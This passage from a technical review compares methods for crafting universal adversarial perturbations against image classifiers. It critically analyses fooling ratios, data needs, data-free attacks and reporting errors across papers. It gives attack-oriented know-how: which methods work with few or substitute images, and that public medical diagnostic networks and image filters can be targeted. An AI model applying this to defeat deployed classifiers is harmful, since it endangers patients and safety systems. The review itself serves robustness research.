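Different outputs require different patterns, since identical patterns would give identical outputs, but the difference may be small. Separating the outputs therefore makes the patterns dissimilar, as Mopuri, Uppala and Babu say, only in a weak sense. On GoogLeNet, two full-budget patterns could give one image different labels while differing by only 95, the average length of DeepFool's change for one photograph, with an angle of 1.4 degrees between them. For two patterns to give most images different labels, their difference would itself have to act as a universal perturbation, so it probably has to be much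 larger than 95. How much larger is unknown, and a generator could still produce one large shared pattern plus a smaller part that varies with z.

Conversely, two unrelated patterns may send most images to the same dominant label, and the diversity loss would then treat them as nearly the same.

It is also unclear how badly a generator would collapse without the diversity loss, because Mopuri and colleagues did not train one with λ = 0. The closest evidence comes from Hayes and Danezis, whose generator also takes random vectors but has no diversity loss. They compared pairs of its outputs with a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The index rose during training but never exceeded 0.8, so the generator did not collapse to a single pattern, although its outputs shared much of their structure. The average squared difference between outputs also kept growing, but this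 is weaker evidence of variety because Hayes and Danezis gradually increased the size of the patterns during training, which alone increases the differences.

### White-box fooling ratios

Mopuri and colleagues drew 100 patterns from each trained generator and tested them on the 50,000 validation images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The table gives the average fooling ratio and the standard deviation over the 100 patterns, next to the original result for DeepFool-UAP:

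| Network | NAG: average | NAG: standard deviation | DeepFool-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.10% | 1.84 | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.44% | 1.56 | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 1.55 | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 2.77 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 2.45 | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.64% | 2.73 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 2.72 | 84.0% |

NAG's average is higher on five of the six networks that both methods attacked. On VGG-F and VGG-16 the two methods are less than a point apart, well within the spread of NAG's patterns. The large lead on GoogLeNet depends on the baseline, since Dai and Shu later reached 87.0% there with DeepFool-UAP.

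The average also understates how useful NAG is to an attacker, who needs only one good pattern and can choose the best of many samples. If the ratios follow a bell curve, the best of 100 patterns should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 84.5% on VGG-16.

These results are no longer the strongest for this kind of attack. Weng and colleagues optimised δ directly with cross-entropy and 20,000 training images, and reached 96.2% on VGG-16 and 94.7% on VGG-19. NAG used half as many images and was also trained with a diversity loss, but the gap of nearly 19 points on VGG-16 is large. Hayes and Danezis report that they couldn't obtain NAG's code and failed to reproduce its results. *NAG* gives an address for public code, so they may have tried before it was released.

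Mopuri and colleagues also trained one generator against all seven networks by adding up their losses. Ten of its patterns fooled the networks on 80.1% of images on average, from 73.7% on VGG-16 to 86.9% on CaffeNet. The seven separate generators average 88.0%, so using one generator for every network lowers the average fooling rate by about eight points.

### Counting the labels after the attack

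To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues added ten patterns to the validation images and averaged the counts of VGG-F's predicted labels. They then counted how many of the most frequent labels made up 95% of the predictions. The count was 257 for NAG and 173 for DeepFool-UAP. The most frequent labels under NAG were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan.

*NAG* attributes the difference to the diversity loss, but this comparison can't show that, because the two methods also differ in many other ways. The result for *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* suggests that other factors matter. Its generator had the same losses with the same weights but trained on images synthesised from the classifier, and its count on VGG-F was only 212. It is also unclear whether the figure of 173 comes from one DeepFool-UAP pattern or several. Ten patterns with different dominant labels would raise the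 combined count even if each pattern alone led to few labels.

A better test of the diversity loss is to change its weight. Mopuri and colleagues did this on ResNet-50, with one generator for each setting:

| Weight of the diversity loss | Fooling ratio | Labels that make up 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

The fooling ratio drops at a weight of 10 because a small increase in the distance between outputs can then offset a large increase in the fooling loss. If both losses are averaged over images in the same way, an increase of 0.1 in the distance offsets an increase of 1.0 in the fooling loss. The fooling loss for an image rises by that much when the probability of its original label goes from 10% to 67%, and the perturbation then no longer fools the network on that image.

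The rise in the number of labels is harder to interpret, because images that a pattern fails to fool also raise the count. In an extreme case, a pattern fools 90% of images and sends them all to one label, while the other 10% keep their original labels, spread evenly over 1,000 classes. Covering 95% of predictions then takes the dominant label plus half of all the classes, or about 500 labels. If the pattern fools only 80% of images, the count rises to about 750, although there is still only one dominant label.

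On ResNet-50, the share of images that kept their labels rose from 11% to 24% as the weight increased from 0.1 to 10. Some of the increase from 253 to 348 labels must therefore come from a weaker attack. Counting only the labels of fooled images would separate the two effects. This problem affects the comparison on VGG-F less, because both methods fooled about 94% of images there.

The count also differs from what the diversity loss encourages. A generator could minimise that loss by giving each pattern its own dominant label, because any two patterns would then lead to different outputs. Each pattern could still cause nearly all images to be classified under one label.

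Mopuri and colleagues chose to compare class probabilities, rather than the outputs of earlier layers, because the resulting patterns looked more varied. The choice made little difference to the fooling ratio, which averaged 93.6% over ten training runs on VGG-F with class probabilities, and 93.9% and 94.8% with the two earlier layers they tried. They chose input vectors of 10 numbers because vectors of 50 or 100 gave nearly the same fooling ratios but less visual variety.

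The right weight for the diversity loss seems to depend on the task. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) reuses both losses on small-image datasets, with a diversity weight of 0.0003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for MNIST.

### Moving through the input space

In another experiment, Mopuri and colleagues picked two random input vectors and ten points on the line between them. The patterns for ResNet-152 changed gradually from one point to the next, and all had high fooling ratios. On GoogLeNet, circular shapes faded out over the first few patterns while curtain-like folds appeared, followed by waves. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu found the same gradual change with five points between two vectors.

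GAN researchers use this test to check whether a generator has memorised its training images. If it has, the images generated from points between two inputs may change abruptly or make no sense. NAG is not trained on example perturbations, so it has none to memorise. We should also expect gradual change from the network's design, since all its operations are continuous and a small change in z can produce only a limited change in the output.

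The steady fooling ratios are more informative, but not surprising, because any point between two vectors with entries from −1 to 1 also has entries in that range, which training covers. The experiment does show that a continuous path of effective patterns can connect two quite different ones. This agrees with earlier evidence, which Mopuri and colleagues cite, that adversarial perturbations fill large connected regions. Mixing the pixel values of two finished patterns would be a harder test, because the generator may not be able to produce the mixtures.

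### Do repeated runs of DeepFool-UAP give the same pattern?

Mopuri and colleagues justify NAG partly by arguing that rerunning older methods can't produce varied perturbations. They say that DeepFool-UAP produces very similar patterns even when the images come in a different order. A year earlier, however, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had described the patterns from reshuffled images as diverse and said that their algorithm can generate many perturbations for one network.

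Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Mopuri and colleagues both studied GoogLeNet but judged similarity differently. The first group relied on the normalised inner products between perturbations, which were low, at most 0.1. The second showed several patterns from each method and compared their appearance. The DeepFool-UAP patterns look alike, while NAG's differ in shape.

These observations don't conflict, since patterns can share a texture and still have a low inner product. For example, the stripes (10, 10, −10, −10) and the same stripes shifted by one pixel, (−10, 10, 10, −10), look like the same texture but have an inner product of zero.

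The runs produce patterns with similar textures, but Mopuri and colleagues go too far when they say that the runs end at very close points in the space of perturbations. Two patterns of equal length with a normalised inner product of 0.1 are 1.34 times that length apart. Neither paper provides a common measure for both methods. *NAG* gives no inner products for its own patterns, and the claim that they are more varied is based on pictures and label counts.

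For a defender, similarity of texture may matter more than distance. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which shares two authors with *NAG*, tests the image-cleaning network of Akhtar and colleagues. The network had trained on DeepFool-UAP patterns and protected GoogLeNet against them, but it did very poorly against patterns from another method. Many DeepFool-UAP patterns together apparently still represent only part of what can fool the classifier.

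NAG's patterns might make better training material, but this is less certain. Mopuri and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu tested it with their own generator, by retraining a classifier for two passes on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. The generator's fooling ratio fell from 75.3% to 62.5%, but a new generator trained against the retrained classifier reached 68.7%. More rounds didn't make the classifier much more robust. The experiment doesn't settle whether diversity helps, because the retraining was short and there was no comparison with less varied patterns.

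### Does NAG model the distribution?

Mopuri and colleagues say that NAG models the distribution of universal perturbations. Chaubey and colleagues repeat this in their survey and say the same of Hayes and Danezis's generator. In a weak sense, this is true of any generator with random inputs, since its outputs always follow some distribution. There are several reasons to doubt the stronger claim that this distribution matches the true one.

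Mopuri and colleagues define which patterns belong to a set but not how often each should occur. The generator therefore has no target distribution to match and could at most cover the set.

It is hard to check how well NAG covers the range of perturbations that fool a classifier, because no one has a representative sample of them. With an ordinary GAN trained on real photographs, researchers can compare the output with photographs it has not seen. Fooling ratios and label counts describe only the perturbations that NAG's generator produces, so they can't show which kinds it leaves out.

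Training does not strongly encourage coverage either. Suppose a generator produces k kinds of pattern equally often, and the distance between outputs is 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. The average distance between two random outputs is then 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from ten kinds to a hundred raises the average by only 0.09, so after the first few kinds, the diversity loss rewards additional kinds only slightly.

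The size of the input also limits which perturbations NAG can produce. With ten input numbers, the generator's outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If a pattern fools most images by a clear margin, it stays effective after small changes to any of its pixel values, so the set of universal perturbations extends in every direction around it. NAG's outputs can at best pass near many parts of this set.

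Researchers could partly measure how close the generator's outputs come to other effective perturbations. They could take patterns that DeepFool-UAP or SPGD computed for the same network and search for the input vector whose output is closest to each. If no input produced a close match, in pixel values or at least in texture, the generator would be missing patterns already known to work. *NAG* does not include such a test.

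## How many images the methods need, and which images will do

All five methods compute δ from photographs, which critics often say would make such attacks impractical. An attacker may have too few photographs, the wrong kind, or none. These problems weaken δ to very different degrees.

### Images and labels

The methods also need a label for each image. SPGD and one version of GAP ordinarily use the correct label, while the others use the classifier's prediction. SPGD can use predictions too, and Liu and colleagues used them when they reran it.

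Predicted labels may even suit the attack better than correct ones. Shafahi and colleagues found that GoogLeNet labels 76.9% of training photographs correctly, so the two labels differ for about 23% of them. For those photographs, lowering the correct label's score need not change the prediction, because the classifier has already chosen another label. Lowering the predicted label's score pushes the classifier towards a different prediction, which is what the fooling ratio counts.

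### Why the computation needs images at all

A universal perturbation has to work on natural images in general. For SPGD, the ideal objective would therefore be the expected loss over the whole distribution μ of such images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,l(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

Nobody can compute this expectation, so the attacker replaces it with the average over a sample, X.

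A small sample is enough to test a finished pattern. If a pattern changes 80% of labels in general, its fooling ratio on 500 random photographs will typically be within about two points of 80%. But the attacker also uses X to choose δ, and some patterns do well on those 500 photographs because of details that other photographs lack. The computation favours such patterns, so δ overfits X, meaning that it works better on X than on new images.

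A simplified calculation shows how the number of photographs matters. Suppose that the slopes of the score gap for each photograph have a shared part of length 1, which is the same for all photographs, and an individual part of length 10. Suppose also that the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. Averaging over N photographs leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the individual parts to a combined length of 10/√N. If δ then moves a distance of 1 along the average slope, the score gap closes by these amounts:

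| Photographs in X | Gain on a photograph in X | Gain on a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

With one photograph, the step is almost entirely specific to that photograph. With 10,000, a new photograph gains almost as much as one in X, and a larger sample could add only another half a per cent. The two lengths are invented, but the shared directions found in real networks should also make the gains large at first and then level off.

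Patterns computed from thousands of images overfit only slightly. A pattern that Shafahi and colleagues computed from 5,000 images with SPGD removed 78% of GoogLeNet's accuracy on training images and 72% on validation images.

### Results with 500 images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool-UAP needed only 500 training images to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images. They considered this remarkable because the training set contained less than one image per class. With 10,000 training images, the method fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of validation images.

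Later runs with 500 images did much worse. Using DeepFool-UAP, Liu and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on 16.6% of images, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed DM-UAP, fooled it on 15.9%. By comparison, random perturbations have a fooling ratio of 8–10%, according to *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019).

Both groups also compared several methods on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The table gives the average white-box fooling ratios. It includes AT-UAP, the method of Li and colleagues that alters each image before updating δ.

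| Method | Liu and colleagues: 500 images | Liu and colleagues: 10,000 | Zhang and colleagues: 500 images | Zhang and colleagues: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-UAP | 28.7% | 79.0% | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| SPGD | 63.0% | 92.8% | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| GAP | 65.6% | 78.9% | 56.5% | 81.9% |
| SGA | 78.6% | 95.3% | 77.9% | 94.5% |
| AT-UAP | – | – | 86.6% | 94.7% |
| DM-UAP | – | – | 92.3% | 95.9% |

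The choice of method matters far more when there are few images. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the best and worst methods were 27 points apart with 10,000 images and 65 points apart with 500. DM-UAP with 500 images did slightly better than SPGD with 10,000.

The fooling rates behind these averages differ widely between networks. With 500 training images, Liu and colleagues' SPGD patterns fooled AlexNet on 92.4% of images but ResNet-152 on only 23.4%. SGA reached about 90% on AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, but 52.1% on ResNet-152.

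ResNet-152 also accounts for much of DM-UAP's reported lead over SGA. Zhang and colleagues report that with 500 images DM-UAP beats SGA by an average of 12.1 points, counting white-box and transfer results together. The lead was 26.4 points for patterns computed on ResNet-152 and between 6.0 and 14.6 points for those computed on the other four networks.

### Too few images or too few updates

A smaller X can also mean fewer updates to δ. Liu and colleagues' usual settings give 800 updates for 10,000 images but only 40 for 500. They don't mention changing these settings for the smaller set. If they kept them, some of the drop in fooling ratio may come from stopping too early.

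An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this suspicion. They computed patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and averaged the fooling ratio over six networks. Adding momentum raised SPGD's average from 37.2% to 54.3% with 500 images, but only from 67.3% to 69.1% with 10,000. Momentum adds no information about other photographs, but it helps when there are few updates and successive sign steps cancel each other. Neither group reports the fooling ratio on X itself, which would help separate the two causes. A pattern has overfitted if it fools X but not new images, and it needs more or better updates if it fails on both.

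DeepFool-UAP has a related problem because it stops as soon as δ fools enough of the images in X. If X is small, it may reach the target after relatively few steps, with a δ that fools few other images.

When Shafahi and colleagues varied the size of X for SPGD on Inception-v3, they largely avoided the problem of too few updates by making more passes over smaller sets: 100 over 500 images, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 over larger sets. A run on 500 images therefore used as many image gradients as a run on 5,000. The attack still became much stronger once X contained more images than ImageNet has classes, which is good evidence that a small X can itself weaken SPGD.

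The number of classes may not be the reason, though. A set of 500 images leaves out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet DM-UAP reached a fooling rate of 96.8% on VGG-16 with 500 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 60% on VGG-19 with only 64 images, while Liu and colleagues got 25.0% when they ran DeepFool-UAP with 500.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the amount of data hardly matters. They optimised δ directly for ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and Adam, and obtained high fooling rates with only 100 images. Adam's built-in momentum may explain why their result looks so different from SPGD's on ResNet-152. But they tested only one network and give the results only as a graph, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

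Studies agree more about large sets. Liu and colleagues, computing patterns on VGG-16, and Zhang and colleagues, using VGG-19, both found that the fooling ratio stopped rising beyond a certain number of images. The usual 10,000 images are therefore a convention rather than a minimum, and the stronger methods need far fewer.

### Photographs from another collection

An attacker who lacks images from the classifier's domain can use other photographs. Published tests disagree about how much this costs.

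*Fast Feature Fool* reports that DeepFool-UAP was much less effective against two ImageNet classifiers when it used photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes in 205 categories. The fooling ratio was 73.1% on CaffeNet and 28.2% on GoogLeNet, compared with the 93.3% and 78.9% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained with ImageNet photographs.

Weng and colleagues found almost no loss. They optimised δ directly with 20,000 photographs, either from ImageNet or from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. They then tested each pattern on the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the average white-box fooling ratio on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for six losses:

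| What the loss does | ImageNet photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the scores with and without δ dissimilar (cosine) | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Lowers the probability of the original label (cross-entropy) | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Does the same with differences between scores | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Raises activity in the hidden layers | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Lowers the original label's score below its strongest rival's | 88.3% | 77.5% |
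| Moves towards the least likely class | 87.9% | 85.4% |

Using COCO lowered the fooling ratio by 2.5 points or less for five of the six losses. For the loss based on the strongest rival, it lowered the ratio by almost 11 points on average and by 14 on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues conclude that the original training data is unnecessary. That is fair for most of the losses they tested, but an attacker with substitute images has to choose the loss carefully.

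Substituting other photographs affected transfer slightly more. With cross-entropy loss, patterns computed on ResNet-50 fooled four other networks on 59.9% of images when the training images came from ImageNet and 56.0% when they came from COCO. For patterns computed on VGG-19, the difference was 0.2 percentage points.

Images from other datasets also work for targeted attacks, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues found in 2020, though they still used ImageNet for non-targeted attacks. When Weng and colleagues tested eight target classes with cross-entropy loss, the targeted success rate was 76.6% with ImageNet images and 74.6% with COCO images. This fits the 2020 study's explanation that photographs act like noise when combined with the perturbation.

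The two sets of results may disagree because the methods differ or because the photographs do. DeepFool-UAP's performance drops much more than the others' when images are scarce, so it may also be more sensitive to which images are used. COCO shows many of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, whereas Places-205 consists of scenes. Running DeepFool-UAP with COCO, or SPGD with Places-205, would show which difference matters.

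*Fast Feature Fool* also reports tests of patterns computed for ImageNet networks on networks of the same type trained on Places-205. On VGG-16, the fooling ratio changed by 18.9 points for DeepFool-UAP but only 4.0 for *Fast Feature Fool*, which the paper presents as an advantage of needing no data. However, DeepFool-UAP started from 78.3% and *Fast Feature Fool* from 47.1%. If both changes were falls, DeepFool-UAP still fooled the new network on about 59% of images, compared with 43% for the data-free pattern. By the same calculation, DeepFool-UAP still led by about four points on GoogLeNet and one point on CaffeNet.

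### Computing δ without photographs

With no images, an attacker can't check whether a label changes and needs something else to aim for. To raise activity in every layer, *Fast Feature Fool* feeds δ into the network by itself and minimises

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(\delta)$$

where l̄ᵢ(δ) is the average activation in layer i and K is usually the number of convolutional layers. The idea is that these false signals will drown out the ones from a real photograph.

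Multiplying the layers' average activations favours increases in the weaker layers. Suppose two layers have averages of 10 and 0.5. Raising either one by 0.5 adds the same amount to their sum, but it multiplies their product by 1.05 for the first layer and by 2 for the second. The method therefore has to disturb every layer and can't just push one to an extreme.

Most pixel values soon reach the limit of ±10, after which clipping cancels any further increase. *Fast Feature Fool* therefore shrinks the pattern to the range from −5 to 5 every 300 steps. The computation took about one to two minutes per network, compared with one to four hours for DeepFool-UAP.

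*Fast Feature Fool* isn't strictly data-free. As Gupta and colleagues point out, it uses 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of δ to keep. That is twice as many images as SGA and DM-UAP used in the small-sample tests, although *Fast Feature Fool* never computes a gradient from the 1,000 images.

*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (GD-UAP, 2018) extends this approach to use whatever the attacker knows about the data. As Weng and colleagues describe it, an attacker who knows the average and spread of the pixel values can draw random images with the same statistics and add δ to them before measuring the activations. An attacker who has real photographs can use those instead.

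In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu use the classifier's weights to create rough substitutes for the photographs it was trained on. They adjust an image's pixel values until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. They repeat this for many classes, then train a generator on the resulting images with NAG's two losses.

Cosine-UAP (2021), from the group behind the sea-lion experiment, uses artificial jigsaw patterns. These are smooth over small areas and contain both fine and coarse detail, as photographs do. The method reduces the cosine similarity between the class scores l(x) for such a pattern alone and the scores with δ added:

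$$\frac{l(x)\cdot l(x+\delta)}{\|l(x)\|_2\,\|l(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

If the scores are (4, 1, 0) before and (1, 4, 0) after, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.47. This loss needs no labels, so it suits artificial images that belong to no class. Weng and colleagues report that two observations motivated the method: most perturbed photographs receive the same label, and their average scores resemble the scores for δ alone. If δ largely determines the output, the background may not need to be a real photograph.

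Lee, Song and Son extended this in 2025 with their pseudo-semantic prior, which uses regions cut from the current δ as training images for the next update. Universal perturbations contain features that resemble real objects, so these regions have more realistic content than random noise, and that content changes as δ is updated.

### A pattern computed from the weights alone

Gupta and colleagues need neither images nor repeated updates. They remove the network's activation functions and replace max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, with averaging. What remains is a linear classifier, whose slopes uᵢ for each class are the same for every image. With K now the number of classes, the pattern against class j is

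$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne j}u_i-u_j\Big)$$

It lowers the score of class j relative to the average of the others, and takes seconds to compute.

The method is not fully universal, because each class has its own pattern and the attacker has to know an image's class to choose the right one. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to keep the classifier from giving one particular label. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a filter for indecent images, where adding the same pattern to every picture would be enough.

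In their tests on VGG-16, using slopes computed at each photograph and aiming for the nearest other class changed 99.4% of labels. Aiming for the average of the other classes lowered this only to 96.2%, but then removing the activation functions lowered it to 46.0%. Removing them discards information about which units in the network each photograph activates, and so which slopes apply to it. It also replaces a separate pattern for each photograph with one for each class, so the 50-point drop isn't due only to the lack of images. Results also varied widely around the 46.0% average, with a fooling ratio below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

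### Fooling ratios with and without images

The original experiments with DeepFool-UAP and *Fast Feature Fool* are directly comparable because both used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Gupta and colleagues used the same budget and also tested on the validation set.

| Network | DeepFool-UAP, 10,000 images | *Fast Feature Fool* | Gupta and colleagues, one pattern per class |
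|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 81.6% | 51.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 80.9% | 47.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 56.4% | – |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 43.6% | – |

*Fast Feature Fool* had an average fooling rate of 61.9% over the five networks, compared with 84.4% for DeepFool-UAP. The gap was about 12 points on the two shallow networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet, and more than 30 on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Starting *Fast Feature Fool* from its finished VGG-F pattern instead of random noise added about two points on the deeper networks. The gap was smaller when each pattern was tested on the four networks it wasn't computed on, where *Fast Feature Fool* averaged 41.3% and DeepFool-UAP 53.6%.

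Weng and colleagues' results suggest that most of the loss comes from the missing photographs rather than from targeting hidden activations. When they maximised hidden activity with photographs present, the fooling ratio was 95.8% on VGG-16 and 95.6% on VGG-19, about twice what *Fast Feature Fool* achieved without them. COCO photographs gave practically the same ratios. The two experiments also used different optimisation settings and measured activity slightly differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

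Training on synthesised images recovers part of the loss. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu trained a generator on such images, and it fooled the classifier from their retraining experiment on 75.3% of images.

The case for data-free methods in 2017 also relied on comparing them with a weak method, DeepFool-UAP. With 500 images, DeepFool-UAP does worse than the data-free *Fast Feature Fool* on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, so an attacker with few photographs seemed better off ignoring them. Such an attacker can now do better by using the photographs with SGA, which reached fooling rates of 68.3%, 89.8% and 88.7% on the same three networks from 500 images in Liu and colleagues' tests, well above *Fast Feature Fool* on each.

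### How far the need for images limits an attacker

None of the five methods requires the classifier's own training data. For a classifier of everyday objects, a few hundred photographs from a public collection should be enough for the stronger methods, so lacking the training data is a small obstacle for an attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also show that their perturbation works on pictures taken with a mobile phone.

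Medical imaging data is often public too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, attacked three diagnostic networks using only public data sets. One contains photographs of skin lesions, another photographs of the retina, and the third 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The trained weights for the skin and X-ray networks are also online, so an attacker needs no private records to compute a perturbation for these networks.

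A hospital's own system is better protected. Its scans may differ from the public ones in equipment, patients or preparation, so the public scans are only substitutes. The tests with COCO and Places-205 don't establish whether using them would weaken the attack by one point or fifty. In fields without public images, such as a manufacturer's inspection of its own parts, even substitutes may be hard to find.

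In such fields, however, the attacker usually lacks the network's weights too, and most data-free methods need the weights as much as the five methods here do. *Fast Feature Fool* requires full access to the layers, and Gupta and colleagues compute their patterns directly from the weights. An attacker without the weights has to compute δ on another network and rely on transfer. Anyone can download a suitable network for ImageNet. For a private task, the attacker would have to either train one, which generally takes far more than 500 images, or send many queries to the target system and learn from its outputs.

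Data-free methods therefore help most when an attacker has a network but no images like those it was built to classify, for example after extracting the weights from a device. Even then, the attacker can tell the number of classes from the weights, which often come with the class names, and can use those names to search for suitable photographs.

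## Comparing the methods across papers and networks

Most tables of published fooling ratios combine experiments that differ in their networks, software or number of patterns, so their rankings of the five methods may be less clear than they seem. A method's rank can depend on whose results for it the table uses.

### The ranking in the SGA paper

Liu and colleagues print a white-box ranking that includes four of the five methods:

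| Method | Average | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82.17% | – | 82.70% | 83.70% | 80.10% | – |
| DeepFool-UAP | 82.46% | 93.30% | 78.90% | 78.30% | 77.80% | 84.00% |
| NAG | 87.08% | 96.44% | 90.37% | 77.57% | 83.78% | 87.24% |
| SGA (with momentum) | 95.93% | 97.43% | 92.12% | 98.36% | 97.69% | 94.04% |

Only the SGA row comes from new experiments. The other rows were copied from the original papers, and some of their figures are for different networks than the ones listed. The 93.30% for DeepFool-UAP and the 96.44% for NAG are listed under AlexNet but were measured on CaffeNet, a closely related network. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepFool-UAP on AlexNet, it reached 86.5%. GAP's average covers only three networks, and its figure listed under GoogLeNet is for Inception-v3. NAG's figures are averages over 100 patterns, while the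 other methods' figures are for one.

All four rows are complete and correctly labelled only for VGG-16 and VGG-19. On these two networks, SGA averages 98.0%, GAP 81.9%, NAG 80.7% and DeepFool-UAP 78.1%. GAP moves from last place to second. SGA's lead is too large for the labelling errors to explain, but the omission of SPGD from the table makes SGA's improvement on earlier work look larger than it was. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, SPGD averaged 92.8%, or 95.2% with momentum.

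Zhang and colleagues, who developed DM-UAP, repeat the errors in their 2025 ranking. They print the same figures for DeepFool-UAP, NAG and GAP, and again list the CaffeNet results under AlexNet.

### The same two networks in different papers

Transfer results vary even more between papers. The next table shows how well patterns computed on VGG-19 fool ResNet-152, and how well patterns computed on ResNet-152 fool VGG-19:

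| Method and experiment | VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-UAP, original | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| NAG, original | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| DeepFool-UAP, run by Liu and colleagues | 28.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepFool-UAP, run by Zhang and colleagues | 30.5% | 47.5% |
| SGA, run by Liu and colleagues | 45.5% | 78.3% |
| SGA, run by Zhang and colleagues | 49.9% | 78.2% |

The SGA figures are for the version with cross-entropy and no momentum. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, SGA transfers better than DeepFool-UAP from VGG-19 to ResNet-152, by 17 points. Taken at face value, the first column would put DeepFool-UAP 12.5 points ahead.

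Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 30 points. The two re-runs of DeepFool-UAP are only two points apart in the first column, and Lee and colleagues report a spread of at most 0.5 points in each fooling ratio for a data-free attack computed on AlexNet. DeepFool-UAP may vary more between runs than that attack, but probably not by almost 30 points.

In Zhang and colleagues' re-run of DeepFool-UAP, transfer from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 was lower than in the original experiment, but transfer in the opposite direction was higher. A weaker re-run should have lowered both, so it doesn't explain the results either. Their pattern for ResNet-152 fooled that network on only 57.4% of images, compared with 84.0% in the original experiment, yet it fooled VGG-19 slightly more often than the original pattern did.

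The reversal suggests that the networks themselves differed. In the two older experiments, patterns transferred better from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 than the other way round. In both re-runs, DeepFool-UAP and SGA patterns transferred better from ResNet-152 to VGG-19. Hashemi and colleagues had also found in 2020 that patterns transferred much better from ResNet-152 to the VGG networks than in reverse.

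Several differences could have this effect, but all of the following explanations are conjecture:

- **Weights.** Different groups have trained and published their own copies of ResNet-152 and VGG-19. Two copies share an architecture but may have different decision boundaries.
- **Software.** Mopuri and colleagues used TensorFlow. Converting a network from one software library to another can change details such as how it treats the edges of an image.
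- **Preprocessing.** One program may shrink a whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, while another crops its centre. Resizing an image after adding δ would also blur the pattern.

Some indirect evidence suggests that weights can matter this much. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, most of them on unlabelled images. A network trained with the first version of MoCo, a method that uses unlabelled images, lost 77% of its accuracy to universal perturbations. One trained with the third version lost 36%, and one trained with labels lost 50%. These training methods differ far more than those of two ordinary copies of ResNet-152 would, so the result shows only that architecture alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. A direct test would be to add one saved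 perturbation to images and run them through several public copies of ResNet-152.

### NAG's eight-point lead

Mopuri and colleagues report that NAG's fooling ratio averages 65.68% over all combinations of source and target network, compared with 57.66% for DeepFool-UAP, and call this a significant improvement of 8%. However, NAG's average covers 49 combinations of seven networks, while DeepFool-UAP's covers 36 combinations of six, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not tested ResNet-50.

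On the 36 combinations that both papers cover, NAG averages 66.9% and DeepFool-UAP 57.7%. The mismatch therefore made NAG's lead look smaller than it was, since the correct difference is about nine points. Separating the two kinds of test is also informative:

| | NAG | DeepFool-UAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, 6 networks | 88.3% | 84.3% | 3.9 points |
| Transfer, 30 pairs | 62.6% | 52.3% | 10.3 points |
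| All 36 combinations | 66.9% | 57.7% | 9.2 points |

Most of NAG's advantage is thus in transfer. DeepFool-UAP did better on only three of the 36 combinations, all with patterns computed on VGG-16.

This calculation corrects the averages, but the baseline is still weak because Mopuri and colleagues took the DeepFool-UAP figures from the earlier paper instead of running both methods on the same copies of the networks. A nine-point difference is smaller than many of the differences between the original DeepFool-UAP results and the re-runs, so differences between the networks could explain part of it.

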